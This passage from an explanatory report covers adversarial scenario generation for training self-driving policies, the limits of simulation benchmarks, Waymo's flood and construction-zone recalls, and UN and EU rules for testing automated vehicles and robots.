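where *b* is the true state of the scene, *A*(*b*) is the adapter's output and *c* is the features that the real policy computed from its images. The second term compares the copy's path *p*(*b*) with the real policy's path *τ*.

The search then has four steps:

1. Adjust one vehicle's steering and acceleration so that it reaches the same place as the ego vehicle at the same time, with penalties for leaving the road, hitting others or moving unrealistically.
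2. Sort the attacks by approach angle and timing, so that the search tries different kinds, and keep the one that comes closest to the ego vehicle in each scene.
3. Hold the attacker's path fixed and find the escape path with the most clearance. Discard the attack if no path stays 4 metres clear after a one-second reaction delay.
4. Generate video of the remaining scenes and train the policy to produce the escape path.

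Step 3 removed 15 percent of the attacks. The researchers kept 50 scenes for each policy and mixed them with ordinary driving, so that attacks made up about 14 percent of the training samples. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per policy, and generating the video took another 70. They estimate that generating video for every attempt during the search would have taken about 4,300 GPU-hours.

The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP, in percent, after training on different sets of 50 scenes.

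| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recovery from small driving errors | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Near misses with the recorded human path as label | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Attacks on the other policy | 15.7 | 30.8 |
| Attacks on the same policy | 12.2 | 19.2 |

Seyam and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from targeting the specific policy. The DiffusionDrive results fit this conclusion, since the policy improved by 18.3 points when trained on attacks against itself but by only 6.7 when trained on attacks against SparseDrive. The SparseDrive results fit less well, because attacks against DiffusionDrive produced 12.3 of the 15.8 points that SparseDrive gained from attacks against itself. Better labels also explain part of the advantage of training on attacks over training on scripted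 scenes. When the researchers added escape paths from their own solver to the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3 to 30.8 percent.

Retraining made measured performance in ordinary driving only slightly worse. On nuScenes recordings, SparseDrive's average distance from the human path rose from 0.609 to 0.668 metres, and DiffusionDrive's rose from 0.574 to 0.580. The rate of collisions in their planned paths hardly changed. But this open-loop test can't show whether the retrained policies brake without reason over a whole drive. The attacks also involved only vehicles, so the study didn't test hazards such as a pedestrian behind a van.

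### When a test becomes training data

Suppose a policy fails in 300 of 1,000 generated scenarios, the developer trains it on those 300, and it then passes all 1,000. The policy may have learned to handle crossing traffic or only to brake for one white car at one junction, and a retest on the same scenes can't show which. Holding back some scenarios from training helps only if they aren't near copies of the training scenes.

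A test set can also lose its value without any training on it. Suppose 20 versions of a policy all have a true collision rate of 20 percent, and the developer runs each through 100 scenarios. Each measured rate will have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will average about 12.5 percent, although that version is no safer than the others.

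The Stuttgart study avoids the most obvious form of this problem because its training scenes came from different recordings and a different image generator than NeuroNCAP's. However, the researchers also used NeuroNCAP to decide which part of the policies to retrain, so the final test was not entirely independent of the training.

A stronger check uses a held-out generator, one that produced none of the training scenes. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained with three generators. CAT uses a motion prediction model to propose paths, then chooses those likely to cause a collision. The second generator follows hand-written rules. The third, the paper's own SAGE, lets the tester adjust the balance between danger and realism. The table gives collision rates in percent.

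| Training scenes | Tested on CAT's scenes | Tested on rule-based scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4 | 46.1 |
| CAT | 29.8 | 38.9 |
| Rule-based | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| SAGE | 30.7 | 33.4 |

Training with CAT reduced collisions by 15.6 points on CAT's own scenes but by only 7.2 on the rule-based ones. A developer who tested only on scenes from the generator used in training would have seen an improvement about twice as large as the one on the rule-based scenes. SAGE ranked second on both sets of scenes, though it generated neither.

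After training three end-to-end policies on generated hazards, *RiskStage* (2026) also tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator separate from its own generator, and found that the training could improve their closed-loop driving. The test used only ten scenarios.

### An adversary that keeps adapting

A fixed set of attacks targets the policy as it was before retraining. ADV-0, a method presented in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), trains the adversary and the policy in turn. The objective is

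max<sub>*θ*</sub> min<sub>*ψ*</sub> E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> × *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

*θ* stands for the policy's parameters and *ψ* for the adversary's. *R* is the reward for action *a* in situation *s* at time step *t*, *γ* is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count less, and E is the average over rollouts. The inner part searches for plausible traffic behaviour that gives the current policy the lowest total reward, and the outer part searches for the driving that earns the most reward against that traffic.

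A traffic model generates several paths for the adversary. ADV-0 lays each one over the paths that the policy recently drove in the same scene and estimates the reward *J* that the policy would earn. It then selects a path with probability proportional to e<sup>−*J*/*τ*</sup>. With a very small *τ*, ADV-0 almost always selects the most harmful path, while a large *τ* makes the choice nearly random. A moderate value produced better policies than either extreme.

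ADV-0 also updates the traffic model. It compares pairs of proposed paths and makes the more harmful one more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from ordinary traffic. As the policy learns to handle old attacks, the comparisons change, which changes the attacks. Because the adversary targets the whole reward, it can also make the car stall or leave its lane. In one test, 21 percent of its attacks caused a failure without a collision, compared with 8 percent for a version that aimed only at collisions.

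The researchers tested policies trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives average crash rates in percent, and "hand-written" is another rule-based generator.

| Training method | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0, traffic model fixed | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
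| ADV-0, traffic model updated | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

Compared with training on recorded traffic, full ADV-0 lowered the crash rate by 8.5 percentage points on its own attacks and by 7.6 to 9.7 points on those of the other three generators. The gain therefore extends beyond the generator used in training. Most of the gain also remained without updates to the traffic model. Across all five tests, the average crash rate fell from 32.0 percent to 25.8 percent with a fixed traffic model and to 24.0 percent with updates.

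All five tests used the same simulator and source of recordings, so they are less independent than their names suggest. The policies received simulated lidar readings and route information, not camera images. They crashed in about 16 percent of ordinary recorded scenes, although replayed cars that couldn't react may have caused some of those crashes.

Another test used dangerous moments found in real recordings instead of ones designed by a generator. With reactive traffic, the near-miss rate was 89.5 percent after training on recorded traffic and 63.5 percent after training with ADV-0. Near misses exclude collisions, so a policy could also lower this rate by crashing more often. That explanation is unlikely, because the share of time in which only braking harder than 6 m/s² would have prevented a crash was also lower with ADV-0, at 33.7 percent compared with 69.7 percent.

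The paper also proves a lower limit on the reward in real traffic:

*J*<sub>real</sub> ≥ *J*<sub>adv</sub> − [√2 × *γ*/(1 − *γ*)] × *V*<sub>max</sub> × √*D*

Here *J*<sub>adv</sub> is the reward against the adversary, *V*<sub>max</sub> is the highest value the policy can expect from any situation, and *D* measures how far the adversary has moved from the original traffic model. With *γ* at 0.99, a common choice, the number in square brackets is 140, so the limit is far too low to be useful unless *D* is tiny. The proof also assumes that real hazards resemble those that are plausible under the traffic model. The experiments are much better evidence than this guarantee.

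An adversary that only minimises reward can also drift towards unavoidable crashes. These teach the policy little, because every action earns about the same penalty, and may push it towards excessive caution. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, add the condition

max<sub>*π*</sub> *J*(*π*, *s*) ≥ *δ*

which requires that at least one policy *π* can earn an acceptable reward *δ* in scenario *s*. They approximate it with a rule-based expert that knows where every vehicle will go, and train the generator to prefer attacks that this expert survives. Attacks that it could not survive fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4 to 0.1 percent of the total.

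The effect on the trained policy is less certain. Its crash rate in ordinary scenes was 14.8 percent after training on avoidable attacks and 16.0 percent after training on unrestricted ones, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Predicting which scenarios the current policy would fail and training on those more often lowered the crash rate more, to 11.8 percent.

### A vision-language model as the adversary

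*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the adversary. During training in CARLA, a program selects the vehicle nearest to the ego vehicle and assigns it a manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly if it is ahead or cutting in if it is in the next lane. Gemini receives the positions and recent movements of both vehicles and edits an ordinary predicted path to make it more dangerous. Other software then smooths the path and checks that a car could drive it. Editing mattered because paths that Gemini wrote from scratch came no closer to the ego vehicle than ordinary ones.

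The policy trained with VILTA crashed in 34 percent of hazardous runs, averaged over three towns. A policy trained with CAT crashed in 57 percent, and VLM-RL, which was trained without an adversary, crashed in 48 percent. But VILTA's editing module created these hazards, so the test favours the policy that had trained on them.

The comparison is fairer in ordinary traffic, where the crash rates were 21, 29 and 25 percent. These differences are weak evidence because each method had only three training runs and the results varied widely between runs. In the third town, the policies trained with VILTA and CAT both crashed in 23 percent of ordinary runs, but those trained with VILTA had 11 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.75 for CAT. This suggests that training may have degraded ordinary driving, although Chen and colleagues say it did not.

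Training on more hazards did not always help. In the town used for training, the policy crashed in 50 percent of hazardous runs when trained on one hazard for every two ordinary scenarios, and in 30 percent when trained on one for every eight.

### Safer or just slower

A policy can reduce its collisions by driving more slowly. In tests on SAGE's scenes, rule-based adversarial training lowered the collision rate from 44 to 33 percent, but average speed fell by 32 percent and the share of the route completed fell from 62 to 50 percent. Training with CAT lowered the collision rate to 37 percent and average speed by 22 percent. The policy trained with SAGE had the lowest collision rate, 31 percent, without driving more slowly, though Nie and colleagues ran this comparison on scenes from their own generator.

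Training with ADV-0 made one planner, PlanTF, choose its speed more conservatively. In recorded traffic, its crash rate fell from 22.0 to 19.9 percent. It also completed slightly more of its route (73.8 percent, up from 72.7), whereas a planner that had become overly cautious in general would be expected to complete less.

The Stuttgart study is less conclusive. In a side experiment with scripted scenes, the researchers replaced every escape path in DiffusionDrive's training data with a label for maximum braking. The policy's collision rate was 33.1 percent, close to the 30.8 percent it achieved with carefully solved escape paths. NeuroNCAP has no following traffic and gives no credit for progress, so it does not penalize a policy that stops too readily.

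The policy in the van example needs to learn to slow down, so lower speed is not always a fault. A tester can distinguish caution from timidity by running the same street with and without the van. A well-trained policy slows down only when the van is there, while a timid one slows down both times. *Fail2Drive*'s paired routes already allow this kind of comparison. Training data can also include such pairs, much as the data for RedVLA's guard included safe runs with a knife on the table.

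## How developers and regulators use these tests

After retraining a policy, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Waymo has published extensively on how it makes that decision, and US recall filings describe some of the failures that followed. Waymo's cars don't run a pure end-to-end policy, but they face the same hazards, and Waymo relies on the same kinds of test.

### Waymo's tests before release

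*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo, describes a test for conflicts that another road user starts and that call for an urgent response. Waymo collects scenarios from human crash data, its own test driving and experts who know the area where the service will run. All the tests run in simulation, but some start from sensor data recorded on a test track or a public road. Staff can therefore stage a dangerous cut-in once, under controlled conditions, and rerun it in the simulator with later software.

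Waymo sets the pass mark using a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. It compares its car with this model on collisions and the risk of serious injury. The standard for reactions is demanding because real drivers get distracted. But the test only covers conflicts that another road user starts, so it leaves out hazards such as a flooded lane or a row of cones.

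Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's other tools. Waymo runs closed-loop simulations, for which it built the Waymo World Model. A program called the Critic checks simulated and real trips for bad driving, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. It examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation, and passes the hardest cases to engineers. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo also runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before opening in a new city.

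The 2022 paper documents its procedure in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it, whereas Waymo has only announced the Critic and gives no figures for how often it misses bad driving. A Critic that recognised collisions but not closed lanes could examine billions of miles without flagging a closure. Waymo argues that without a good Critic its driving software risks "grading its own homework", but Waymo also built and tuned the Critic.

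Google DeepMind's published safety evaluation for its robot models, the ASIMOV benchmark, uses real images and hospital injury reports to test whether a model can tell if an action or instruction would be dangerous. It tests the model's verbal answers, not the robot's movements. A model might correctly answer that a knife in a bowl is a hazard, and the arm it controls might still close its gripper on the knife. The Veo simulator study ran the policies, but its real trials measured task success. Neither evaluation sets a pass mark for harm comparable to Waymo's attentive-driver benchmark.

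### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. On 6 May, Waymo reported this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. On higher-speed roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

The car had detected the water, so at least part of the failure was in deciding what to do about it. The car would have passed a test that only counted how often it detected floods. VAD failed in a similar way in NeuroNCAP when it drove into stationary vehicles that it had located.

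On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when there was a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall and asked for an amended report.

### The construction-zone recalls

The June recall followed two groups of incidents, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its report is dated 12 June, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement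 letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). There were no injuries or collisions, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

Waymo left the cause field blank in both the flood and construction filings, but it described the construction defect as cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A developer can test for the first fault by showing the car many closures. The second may appear only when a closure coincides with another hazard, such as a slow truck beside the cones.

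Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might already be inside one. But cars entered closed lanes again in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next recall filing, as reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

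California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo had completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

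### What the recalls reveal about testing

Floods and road works are familiar hazards, and Waymo's engineers hardly needed an automatic search to think of them. Safe2Drive, which consists mostly of work zones, came out in the same month as the June recall.

A recall filing describes a defect, the incidents that exposed it and the remedy, but not earlier tests, so Waymo's filings don't show whether it had tested lane closures. Waymo may have tested them and seen no failures, seen some and judged the risk acceptable, or tested the wrong kinds of closure. The filings also don't mention the onboard layer that checks each planned path, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether that layer missed the closed lanes or was never designed to detect them.

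The software could have passed every test and still had these incidents. Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 freeway closures a day, a figure invented for illustration. The eleven incidents in the 40 days to 9 November would be a failure rate of about 0.03 percent. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 11,000 representative closures for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A large test could therefore pass software that fails every few days across a fleet. Failures also cluster because every car runs the same software. Seven cars entered construction lanes in one region on a single day.

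Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the closed-lane incidents don't change that figure because none ended in a collision. To find such failures, a test has to count entering a closed lane as a failure even without a collision.

Waymo's school bus recall is another case in which a remedy may not have worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars could stop for a school bus and then move off while the bus's lights were still flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the software update meant to fix this had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

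### What the rules require for cars

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first rules for driverless systems, in two texts (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale under a 1958 agreement, including EU members and Japan. A parallel global technical regulation is open to countries outside that agreement, such as the United States and China. Both countries endorsed the framework, but each must still put the requirements through its own rule-making before they become binding there.

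The proposed global text requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must monitor their vehicles after release. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report.

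The manufacturer therefore has to show that a simulator is credible for the way it is used, but the simulator doesn't have to reach a fixed score. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a late amendment to the global text requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This requirement should reveal when a world model misses as many crashes as Vista did, but only if the manufacturer has measured collision recall.

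Older rules give more detail on what credibility means. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, already include criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains. The UN rules for driver assistance that a human supervises, also on EUR-Lex, devote an annex to the subject. It divides credibility into five properties:

- what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- how accurately it reproduces real data
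- how sound its data and algorithms are
- what training and procedures its users need
- how well it suits the system and conditions under test

Accuracy is the property most closely related to the measurements of optimism bias, but accuracy on ordinary driving can hide that bias, as it did in the Wisconsin study. A useful credibility check would have to compare the simulator with real collisions or staged near-collisions. Regulators have not settled how strict such checks should be. According to GlobalAutoRegs, credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins were still open issues at a later workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN rules.

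None of these provisions requires adversarial search. Regulation 185 does address coverage, meaning how well the scenarios represent the driving situations needed to check each requirement. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the simulation software vendor Foretellix, quotes an annex under which manufacturers can measure coverage of both the input scenarios and the car's resulting behaviour. A developer could cover cut-ins thoroughly by testing an evenly spaced grid of speeds and distances, without searching between the grid points for a combination that causes a crash.

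Draft guidance on the two texts comes closer to a search for failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor could ask for changes to the manufacturer's scenarios, such as different starting conditions or wider speed ranges. These changes could reach the limits of the conditions in which the manufacturer says the car can drive, and sometimes exceed them. For Waymo's flood remedy, the obvious test is just outside those limits, where the weather controls fail to predict a flood and the car encounters one. But the guidance adds no new obligations, and an assessor who tries a few variations will find fewer failures than a program that tries thousands.

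In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers currently certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect. In its flood and construction recall filings, Waymo left the field for a breached federal standard blank, so both recalls concern defects rather than a failed official test. States add their own controls, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that the global text also avoids a single performance threshold.

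### What the rules require for robots

Robot arms fall under machinery law. In the EU, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risks but has no provisions specific to machine learning. Its replacement, Regulation 2023/1230, requires an outside body to assess systems that perform a safety function and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

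That condition may leave out many VLAs. If a learned policy decides where the arm moves while conventional software limits its speed and stops it near people, the manufacturer can argue that only the conventional software performs a safety function. It is also unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, concentrates on protections such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force. These can reduce injuries whatever policy controls the arm, but they would not stop the robot in the RedVLA test from putting a book on a lit stove, because it can do that slowly, gently and well away from people. The standard gives no method for testing a learned policy with new scenes or instructions, and it doesn't require adversarial search.

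### Who should see the results

Developers have sound reasons to keep their scenario sets private. A set takes years of driving and engineering to build, and competitors could copy it. Publishing the scenarios can also spoil the test, because any developer could then train on them. A list of simulated failures is also easy to misread, since some are unavoidable and others come from rendering faults.

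In January 2022 Waymo sued California's motor vehicle department to keep parts of its permit application secret, including how its cars handle certain emergencies. Waymo argued that those parts were trade secrets, and a judge ruled in its favour the following month.

One argument for independent tests is that developers' own tests have weaknesses. Gao and colleagues found that driving models tended to do best on the benchmark their developers had used. A developer also chooses the simulator, the hazards and the definition of failure, and has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can't repeat the tests that preceded Waymo's return to freeways in June, so they learned from incidents on public roads that the remedy was inadequate.

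An independent assessor could keep its test scenarios private, run each new version of a policy on them and replace scenarios as developers learn about them. Under a proposal from the engineering society SAE, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors would run their own tests to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests. Such checks could catch false reporting and some simulator errors, but they would miss any hazard that neither side had included.

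Developers could also publish more without revealing their test scenes. For each type of hazard, they could report the number of runs, the number of avoidable failures and the simulator's collision recall. If Waymo had published those figures for freeway closures, outsiders could have judged in June how much evidence supported its remedy.
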